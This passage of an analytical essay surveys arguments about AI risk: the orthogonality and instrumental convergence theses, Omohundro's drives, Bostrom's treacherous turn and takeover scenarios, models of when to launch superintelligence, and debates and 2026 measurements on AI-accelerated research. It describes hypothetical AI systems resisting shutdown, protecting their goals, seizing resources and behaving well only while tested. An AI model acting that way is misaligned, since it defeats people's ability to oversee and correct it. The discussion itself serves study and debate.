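The argument from present lives does not depend on the value of the distant future, but it does require a sizeable probability of disaster. If the risk were one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, while road accidents kill more than a million people every year. A sceptic therefore has to dispute either how likely the disaster is or whether anyone can make it less likely.

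### Intelligence and goals

This arithmetic gives no reason to think that AI is dangerous. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) had argued that a superintelligence might become unstoppably powerful, so its designers must give it human-friendly motivations. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) explained why a superintelligence would not acquire such motivations simply by being intelligent.

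Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to an end. A planner can use that skill to pursue any end, and improving it does not change the end. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

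The main objection to the thesis is that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and act on them, an argument that persuaded Yudkowsky in his youth. Bostrom replied that the thesis could hold even if nobody can fully understand a moral truth without being moved by it, because a machine might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, which is the ability that would matter to anyone in his way.

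This reply succeeds because the thesis makes only a modest claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom pointed out in a note that it does not cover how easy it would be to build a machine with any particular goal. He wrote that a machine with competent designers will have the goal they chose, and that one made by copying a human brain may inherit human motives. The thesis refutes the idea that a superintelligence must be good, but showing that it will probably be bad takes a further argument about how people actually build such systems.

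### Survival and resources

Bostrom's other thesis came from Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro presented the argument at a conference in Memphis that March, using a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argues that the robot has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no chess. Better algorithms would improve its future play, so it has a reason to improve itself. It would play less chess if someone changed its goal to draughts, so it has a reason to protect its goal. Matter, energy and computing time all help with chess, so it has a reason to acquire them, whoever they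 belong to. Nobody programmed in these aims, which all follow from the robot's goal and its circumstances.

Omohundro also argued that self-improving systems would develop consistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off. Omohundro thought a system that examined itself would find and remove such loops, and would then act as if it were maximizing a single measure of value. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that expects nobody to exploit its inconsistencies, or that refuses to bet, loses little by keeping them. His doubt matters because a system without a definite goal has less to protect.

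Bostrom restated the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims are useful for so many final goals. They include staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to fill in their tax returns, for example, but most of them do it, whatever their other goals.

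He also gave exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust its promises. An agent with powerful competitors might have no resources left to take. A software agent that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve itself if the copies have the same goal.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University site, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves that the program searches. More computing power lets the program search more chess positions, but it will never find the plan of disabling the off switch, because that plan is not a sequence of chess moves.

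The objection is correct about ordinary chess programs, including ones that play far better than any human. But Omohundro was describing a system that chooses actions in the world and predicts their effects. If it can consider running commands on the computer that hosts it, it can affect whether it is shut down. The objection therefore limits the thesis to systems that plan actions in the real world and can represent themselves as part of it. Developers have strong commercial reasons to build such systems because they are more useful than programs that only play chess.

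Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the idea, while adults in his audiences stood up red in the face to argue with him. Adults could follow the same logic as the nephew and still reasonably ask whether real systems would have goals of that kind, and how strongly they would pursue them.

The two theses are most alarming in combination. Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Orthogonality means its intelligence would not lead it to find this goal silly. Instrumental convergence means it would have reasons to seize matter and energy, and to remove anyone who might stop it. A limited goal would not necessarily prevent this. Bostrom imagined a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it had finished, it could keep using more resources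 to recheck the count, as long as each check slightly raised the probability of success and sacrificed nothing it valued.

That last condition suggests a remedy: make the machine count further effort as a loss. But designers would have to set the size of that loss correctly. Bostrom also warned against being reassured by good behaviour in the meantime, because a machine that cooperates to serve its goal will stop as soon as something else serves that goal better.

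### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined Good's feedback loop with both theses from 2012. It added an equation for the speed of the explosion and explained how the loop could lead to a takeover. If one project gets far enough ahead of its rivals, its machine could gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate the world. He needed this step because a machine with bad goals could not simply do as it liked if it had many equally powerful rivals.

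The book also develops the warning about good behaviour into what Bostrom called the treacherous turn. While an AI is weak, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals, since people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough, that reason disappears. Good behaviour during testing is therefore weak evidence of good goals if the AI understands that it is being tested, so competent people could release a dangerous system even after taking sensible precautions. To test the theory, researchers would need other evidence, such as evidence about how the system arrives at its behaviour.

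Much of the book concerns remedies, which Bostrom divided into limiting what a machine can do and shaping its goals. An owner might confine the machine, or set up tripwires that shut it down if it behaves suspiciously. Like Vinge, he thought such limits would not hold a superintelligence for long. Shaping its goals would last longer but is difficult, because a machine can satisfy the words of an instruction in a way that nobody intended. Bostrom therefore gave serious attention to indirect methods such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which the machine works out what people would want on reflection.

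He also returned to the question of timing when he discussed whether to encourage faster computers or research on copying human brains. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, summarises this discussion. He was wary of faster hardware, but the summary includes the point that people alive now may die before the technology that could save them arrives, so a person-affecting view favours speed.

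The book sold well and made the subject respectable to many people who would not have read about it on a mailing list. Elon Musk recommended it and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Specialist reviewers were more critical. Like Müller, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity. He also objected to Bostrom's assumption that enough intelligence would bring almost unlimited power. Davis thought that the problem of goals might be easier than Bostrom supposed. He suggested that designers could choose some admirable people who are now dead and instruct the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Edward Geist, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, doubted that the problem existed.

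Davis's criticism of the link between intelligence and power is the stronger one. However clever the planner, a plan can fail for lack of information, materials or time, and the book's most dramatic scenarios pass over these obstacles quickly. His proposal about admirable people addresses only part of the difficulty. Bostrom could accept that a superintelligence would know what those people would have disapproved of, but still ask how designers could make it care, and how they could tell whether it cared before it was too powerful to correct.

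### The surgery analogy

Bostrom (2026) returned to the question of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this time counting only people who already exist. He was replying partly to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because 170,000 people die every day. He compared humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation.

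In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching it now, with a probability *x* that it kills everybody at once, raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

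This number depends on the assumption that success would end ageing. If success added only 20 years of life of the same quality, the threshold would be 33%. The model also treats a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year one, and Bostrom admitted that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Most importantly, the model compares launching now with never launching, when the real alternative may be to launch later and more safely.

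Bostrom's later models allow for delay. If people have 40 years left on average, each has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying during a one-year wait. The wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion. At a 50% risk of catastrophe, a year's research would have to bring the risk below about 49%. At a 5% risk, it would have to roughly halve the risk. This is why Bostrom found that an immediate launch is usually better when the risk is low, while a higher risk usually justifies a delay of a few years. Launching early is also better when safety research is very slow, because people gain little by waiting. When the risk is extreme and safety research makes hardly any progress, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

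Bostrom expected safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superhuman work, since they could then study the system and use it in their research. For many settings, the best course in his models is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full release, which he summarized as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In 2014 he had urged people to solve the problem of control before anyone built a superintelligence. The new plan depends on an advanced system being safe enough to study, and on its owners being willing to hold it back when rivals are close behind.

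Bostrom has changed his emphasis more than his principles. In 2002 he suggested in a note that the daily death toll might count as part of an existential disaster if the survival of present people matters enough. In 2003 he wrote that someone who cares mainly about present people should value speed. A total utilitarian, by contrast, would accept more than 10 million years of delay to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. For people alive now, on the 2026 figures, reducing the risk from 50% to 49% is worth a delay of only nine or ten months.

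The argument from present lives therefore gives a strong reason to worry about extinction but a much weaker reason to delay superintelligence. Someone who uses it to avoid speculating about the distant future has to count the lives that a successful superintelligence might save as well as those that a failed one would end. That benefit is also speculative, because a 1,400-year life expectancy assumes that superintelligence can solve ageing, which nobody has shown.

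In the foreword to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he had set aside the impersonal view, which also counts future generations, and that a full judgement would have to include other factors. He also listed ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, drive the work to less scrupulous developers, or become a permanent ban, which might be an existential disaster by his 2002 definition.

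In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he found abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom had written that his models did not by themselves imply any policy. But under several of them, it is better to reach advanced AI sooner than it would otherwise arrive, and developers who want to hurry can quote that half of the advice without carrying out the other half, which is to pause.

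## Would improvement accelerate? The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and later measurements

Bostrom's advice to pause shortly before full release assumes that developers will have some months to do so. That depends on how quickly AI systems improve once they do most of the work of improving AI, and on whether one project could get far ahead of every rival in the meantime. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated both questions in 2008 with very little data, but some measurements were available by the end of 2026.

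### A growth equation

Let *I* stand for the ability of AI systems to do AI research, and suppose they do all of that research themselves. A simple equation for their progress is

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵏ

The constant *c* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *k* depends on the returns on research. If *k* is 2, systems that are twice as able progress four times as fast. If *k* is 1, they progress twice as fast. If *k* is 1/2, they progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because the remaining improvements have become harder to find. The table compares these cases, with *c* = 1 and *I* starting at 1.

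| *k* | Solution | *I* at *t* = 0.9 | Time each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 10 | Half as long as the one before |
| 1 | eᵗ | 2.5 | As long as the one before |
| 1/2 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 2.1 | 1.4 times as long as the one before |

When *k* is 2, ability becomes infinite at *t* = 1. In general, each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵏ times as long as the one before. If *k* is above 1, this factor is less than one, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, as in Solomonoff's model, where *k* is close to 2. If *k* is 1 or less, the doublings never get shorter and ability stays finite at every date. Growth can still be very fast, since a system that doubles its ability every year is about a thousand times as able after ten years.

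In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set the rate of improvement equal to optimization power (skilled design effort) divided by recalcitrance (the effort a given improvement takes). If machines supply all the effort, optimization power rises in proportion to *I*, and constant recalcitrance gives *k* = 1. To get *k* = 2, recalcitrance would have to halve every time ability doubled. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level, since a machine that could read well might quickly absorb the world's libraries, and its owners could buy it more hardware. But a system can absorb the libraries only once, and gains like that could greatly increase its ability in a short time without making *k* exceed 1.

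### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson began with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that each help to improve the others. It plans to spend millions improving them in private, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

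The closest real case Hanson knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team lost most of its funding a few years later, and its tools never made it dramatically better even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped, because he thought most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

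Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. The tools helped the team write and share documents, but the people designing the next tools had the same brains as before, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be improving the designer.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. He later wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence had not become exponentially harder to find. Humans then invented agriculture, science and computers, but could not use the proceeds to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to make such improvements to itself, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than ours.

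He called this version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also weaker if, as Hanson thought, people succeeded largely because they could copy one another's ideas. In that case, the evidence from evolution favours a large population of minds that share what they learn over a single mind that redesigns itself. An AI system might fit either description, since its owners can copy it many times and the copies can share what they learn much more completely than people can.

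Yudkowsky also thought a moderate outcome unlikely. He argued that if a system's output feeds back into its own ability, progress should either die out or shoot upwards, and only a very precise degree of diminishing returns would keep it steady. In the growth equation, that degree is *k* = 1. But a gradual outcome doesn't require as precise a value as he supposed, because nearby values also give nearly steady growth for a long time. If *k* is 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and ability must rise a thousandfold before the doubling time halves.

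Hanson preferred to extrapolate from the whole economy. By his estimates, it doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted, every thousand years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster at the first transition and about 65 times faster at the second. A similar jump from today's economy would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. This forecast relies on only two transitions, and the pattern doesn't explain what would cause a third.

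Both men thought that machines could make the world change far faster than it ever had, but they disagreed about what *I* should stand for. Yudkowsky used it for the ability of one system, which might start small and overtake everyone else within days or weeks. Hanson used it for the ability of a whole economy, in which any one project gets most of its improvements from outside, and he expected AI projects to trade with and copy one another, as firms do. Yudkowsky thought AI designs would differ too much for the systems to swap parts of their minds, and that one AI might seize the poorly defended computers on the internet and keep the others out.

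The exponent *k* also affects whether a small lead grows. Suppose a rival starts with 90% of the leader's ability and they share nothing. By *t* = 0.99 in the growth equation, the rival has 93% of the leader's ability if *k* is 1/2, still 90% if *k* is 1, and only 8% if *k* is 2. A small lead becomes overwhelming only when *k* is above 1, and even then the rival can keep up by copying.

Hanson granted that small teams had sometimes acquired disproportionate power, and that one form of life seemed to have eliminated every other on Earth. He listed conditions that help one competitor dominate, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that hold a winner back, such as information leaks and shared standards. He thought farming and industry had produced less dominant winners mainly because information leaked. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list. He added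 "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work, and said he focused mostly on this and on the advantage of early wins.

Later AI systems provide partial support for both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts by hand, because he thought a mind needed a huge stock of knowledge more than a clever architecture. Language models need an enormous amount of text, but they learn from it with a general method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Rival companies use very similar methods, as Hanson would have expected.

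### Chalmers's premise and the chain reaction

Chalmers stated the disputed step more precisely in 2010. His proportionality thesis is that when a system's intelligence increases by some proportion, the intelligence of the systems it can design increases by at least that proportion. If people can build a machine 10% more capable than themselves, it can build one 10% more capable again, and the gains compound. The 49th generation would be over a hundred times as capable as the people.

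The thesis doesn't specify how long a generation takes. If each takes a year, a hundredfold gain takes about half a century and *k* is 1. This was enough for Chalmers, who claimed only that far superhuman AI would follow within decades of slightly superhuman AI. To reach infinity in finite time, he would also have needed the generations to become steadily shorter.

Chalmers considered the objection that each gain might be smaller than the last. He replied that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example was Turing, who designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered. In one scenario in his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky imagines engineers building a machine as clever as von Neumann that does much less interesting work than von Neumann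 did, because scientists have already made the easy discoveries.

That scenario is the "intelligence fizzle", one of three he describes. In the fizzle, each gain in performance requires exponentially more effort, so effort *w* returns only log(*w*). Reinvesting the return gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is hardly any larger. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908, and reinvestment never raises it above 6.915. In "intelligence combustion", a view he roughly attributes to Hanson, AI gradually speeds up a world economy that keeps growing exponentially. In the "intelligence explosion", one system improves itself so quickly that it no longer has to wait for the economy.

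The paper develops his comparison with Fermi's reactor to show why delays matter. The reaction doubled only every two minutes because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without those neutrons, the multiplication factor (the average number of new neutrons per neutron) would have been 0.9946 instead of 1.0006, too low to sustain a reaction. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can improve by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing computer time, could grow much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

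A multiplication factor above 1 does not imply an exponent above 1, because a chain reaction whose cycles all take the same time grows exponentially, which is the case *k* = 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar "reproduction number" for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it exceeds 1, the effects of small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. A system can pass that point before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid without self-amplification, for instance because people keep adding chips. The speed or steadiness of a trend is therefore poor evidence for or against an explosion.

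Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI. He proposed that each side write down its theory of returns so that historical evidence could refute some of these theories. This was an advance on Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, though most of Yudkowsky's argument was still informal.

### Objections from diminishing returns

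In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave several reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. He argued that a system can get better at a task without getting better at improving its performance. He also pointed to computational complexity. If a program must try all 2ⁿ possible solutions to a problem with n items, doubling the computer's speed lets it handle only one more item in the same time. This matters for exhaustive search, but engineers seldom need a perfect solution. People have greatly improved AI systems without solving any such problem exactly, and machines could use the same shortcuts.

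Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* argued that prediction depends on data. Given the same evidence, a better reasoner can approach the best possible prediction but cannot beat it, so rewriting its own software eventually stops helping. He concluded that policy should address who holds data. The limit is real, but his argument does not show that present systems are near it. People learn to talk from far fewer words than language models need, which suggests that software could still improve a lot.

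Information can also be slow to gather. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates agents that choose which hypotheses to test. Each picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, its "intelligence", and otherwise picks at random. Even if almost every hypothesis is useless, an agent with β = 0.9 can progress at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. An agent that always picked the best hypothesis still needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one. But the ninefold limit follows from the model's definition of intelligence, which doesn't let a more intelligent agent think of better hypotheses or invent a quicker test. Luuk grants that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, and much of AI research is digital, so the objection is stronger against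 a sudden leap in biology or manufacturing.

David Thorstad gave the fullest philosophical criticism in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argued that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, which its defenders had not provided. He pointed out that ideas become harder to find in most fields, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction.

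Whether progress in chess looks steady or exponential depends on the scale. A fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's expected odds by a fixed amount, so steady growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. An intelligence explosion depends on how much a gain in ability adds to research, which a chess rating does not measure.

His point about ideas is more serious. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues later supplied the figures on hardware researchers that Hanson had wanted in 1998. They found that chip research had become harder. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

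But this doesn't rule out an explosion. In just over forty years, density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers. Progress stayed steady because the number of human researchers grows slowly. If the researchers were programs, each doubling of computing power could double their number, and each doubling of their number would bring several more doublings of computing power. Progress would then accelerate even though each idea was harder to find than the last.

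The break-even value is one doubling of the product for each doubling of research effort. If a workforce of machines grows in proportion to its own product, *k* is above 1 when the return on research effort exceeds this value and below 1 when it falls short. Thorstad is right that the defenders need evidence about the actual return. The chip figures do not settle the question, because better chips also required new factories and machinery that a larger research staff could not have replaced.

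### Software research and the need for chips

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, applied this test to AI software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a case where AI had fully automated software research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so the loop would need no new factories. In a later paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the return at about 1.2 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought there was about a 60% chance that such a loop would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

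The range includes both progress that slows down and progress that accelerates very rapidly, so the central estimate deserves little weight. The historical data also come from a period when researchers' computing power grew almost every year. If some of their success depended on that growth, a larger research staff without more computing power would achieve less than the estimate implies.

The main dispute is how much limited computing power would hold back progress if AI greatly increased the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Forethought's researchers reply that better researchers would choose their experiments more carefully,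 run smaller ones and stop the bad ones early. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether labour can replace experimental computing power at AI companies, and found that it could under one model of the data but not under another.

Some algorithms also seem to help mainly when developers use them at large scale. In their appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If compute is fixed at 100, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further adds nothing. They also offer a less discouraging explanation for the evidence, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were aiming for large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for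 different algorithms.

Acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose training needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that one eventually needed no computing power, total efficiency would only double. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest and so far picks only the low-hanging fruit. Early results can then look spectacular but be weak evidence of how the rest of the harvest will go.

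METR tried a small version of this, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It set six AI models to work on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took them about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. The models started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend, and made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but a self-sustaining loop would have to keep finding improvements after the easy ones were gone.

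### How much faster do people work with AI?

Most of the evidence concerns AI as an assistant. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. The tools made tasks take 19% longer, although the developers believed they had worked faster. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that the developers who returned for a later trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The true gain may be larger, because selection effects excluded some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most.

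A trial of this kind can separate the effect of AI from a developer's impression of it, which surveys cannot. In a survey published that May, METR (2026) found that technical workers estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable. Their estimate for March 2025, close to when the trial had found a slowdown, was 1.3 times. The two groups did different work, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but they are a good reason to discount people's reports of their own speed.

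AI companies have relied heavily on such reports. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its argument about AI research. The staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

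In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how its staff had moved from copying snippets from a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues quote two of its figures. Engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. In April, the model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, against 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a long program can be worse than a short one. The comparison of decisions is more relevant because many people expect judgement to be the last part of research that machines master, but Anthropic selected and judged the cases itself.

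In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Marcus objected that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control. This fairly described most of the evidence in June, but it does not show that the feedback is weak, because a feedback loop can strengthen even when people do part of the work.

Anthropic's September figure, that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development, measures who does the work rather than how much faster it goes. A company could hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI and gain little speed if the tasks were easy or people had to check everything. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam points out that in the same data, AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously.

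### Is the loop strong enough?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, found OpenAI's data more telling. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. The success rate fell as tasks got longer, reaching 80% at roughly 15 minutes. Judging by benchmark scores, a model of that generation should have reached 80% at about four hours, or 16 times as long. Naam concluded that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks imply and that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

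The 15-minute figure is good evidence that OpenAI could not have left its models to do research alone. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, because a person who steps in every 15 minutes may still get far more done in a day. Naam acknowledged that the benchmark tasks differ from OpenAI's and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller gap, between a threshold of 15% and an actual figure of about 9%. Both numbers depend on rough assumptions. In their calculation, the loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities is more than 1: the return to research, the amount by which one unit of capability raises research effort, and the response of capability to better algorithms. They estimated the third at 6.5 and the first at 1, because algorithms were improving about threefold a year while staff and experimental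 computing power also grew about threefold. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The actual figure comes from a report by Anthropic's engineers that AI made them four times as productive. Over the same period, the company's models gained 16 units on the capability index, so the reported gain is about 9% per unit, compounded.

Reasonable changes to these inputs can reverse the conclusion. Their table includes an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still growing threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. But salaries have been only about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in productivity raises that effort only 1.6 times. The 9% then falls to about 3%, and the loop would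 have to be five times stronger to sustain itself, which is the bottom of Naam's range.

The engineers' fourfold figure is probably also too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. They have shown which numbers matter, and AI companies could supply most of them. No company had published how much it spends on running AI models for research, though OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

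### The METR report of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic was the first detailed outside look at a company's own data. It measured progress with an index of test scores, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's investigators spent 11 weeks with the company's data and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, though they were very unsure of that share.

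This went further than Anthropic's earlier statements. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which does not establish a doubling. That figure appeared in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document describing the model's tests and risks. METR could include models that Anthropic had not released, which raised its estimate. Naam had argued in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating, and this was still defensible for the public models he was looking at.

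In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest model as they would have been without AI. METR regarded this as very weak evidence, but even a true twelvefold gain could mean that the company's pace only doubled. If labour counts for a third of research effort, 12 times the labour multiplies that effort by only about 2.3.

Several things could make the doubling misleading. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and the period METR used for comparison may have been unusually slow. A change of method can also speed up progress without a feedback loop. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Capabilities rose two to three times faster among those models on three of its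 measures, but did not accelerate on a fourth.

Above all, a doubled pace does not show that *k* is above 1. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period, and METR ruled out only that this growth had sped up. The acceleration would be self-sustaining, in the sense Cunningham and colleagues use, only if it continued without any growth in staff or chips, and no company has tried holding both fixed. AI assistance could double the pace of research without raising it further, or the gain could fade as the remaining problems got harder. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but its investigators had changed their minds about this several times and had no confidence in the conclusion.

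The report should still shift a sceptic's view. A year earlier, it was reasonable to say that AI had not measurably sped up AI research. Mowshowitz notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold set in its own safety policy. METR also judged that the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

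Faster progress on tasks that are easy to check may not bring equally fast progress elsewhere. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming. In those fields, developers could check the answers and give AI systems thousands of rounds of practice, and within a few years the systems went from worse than most people to better than the best. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that general superintelligence would follow soon after automated AI research, because systems would still need slow practice in the real world. Both could be right, since a company might train AI systems in mathematics and programming ten times faster while those systems learned to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty no faster than before.

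### One company or many

In 2026 Anthropic resembled UberTool in some respects. It used its models to build better ones, and by October it had three unreleased models trained since the summer. But it sold its models to outsiders, and people still directed the research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the work but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. So far the process of AI improving AI has involved a company and its suppliers, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a single program rewriting itself.

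METR examined only Anthropic, so its report cannot show whether the company was getting further ahead of its rivals. McCandlish said Anthropic had removed the details of what was driving the speed-up partly because they were commercially sensitive and partly because they might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Hanson had expected leaks of this kind of information to keep competitors close. If AI companies learn to prevent such leaks, a small lead could last much longer than he expected, and it would also grow if *k* is above 1.

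## How AI researchers turned a speculative danger into concrete research problems

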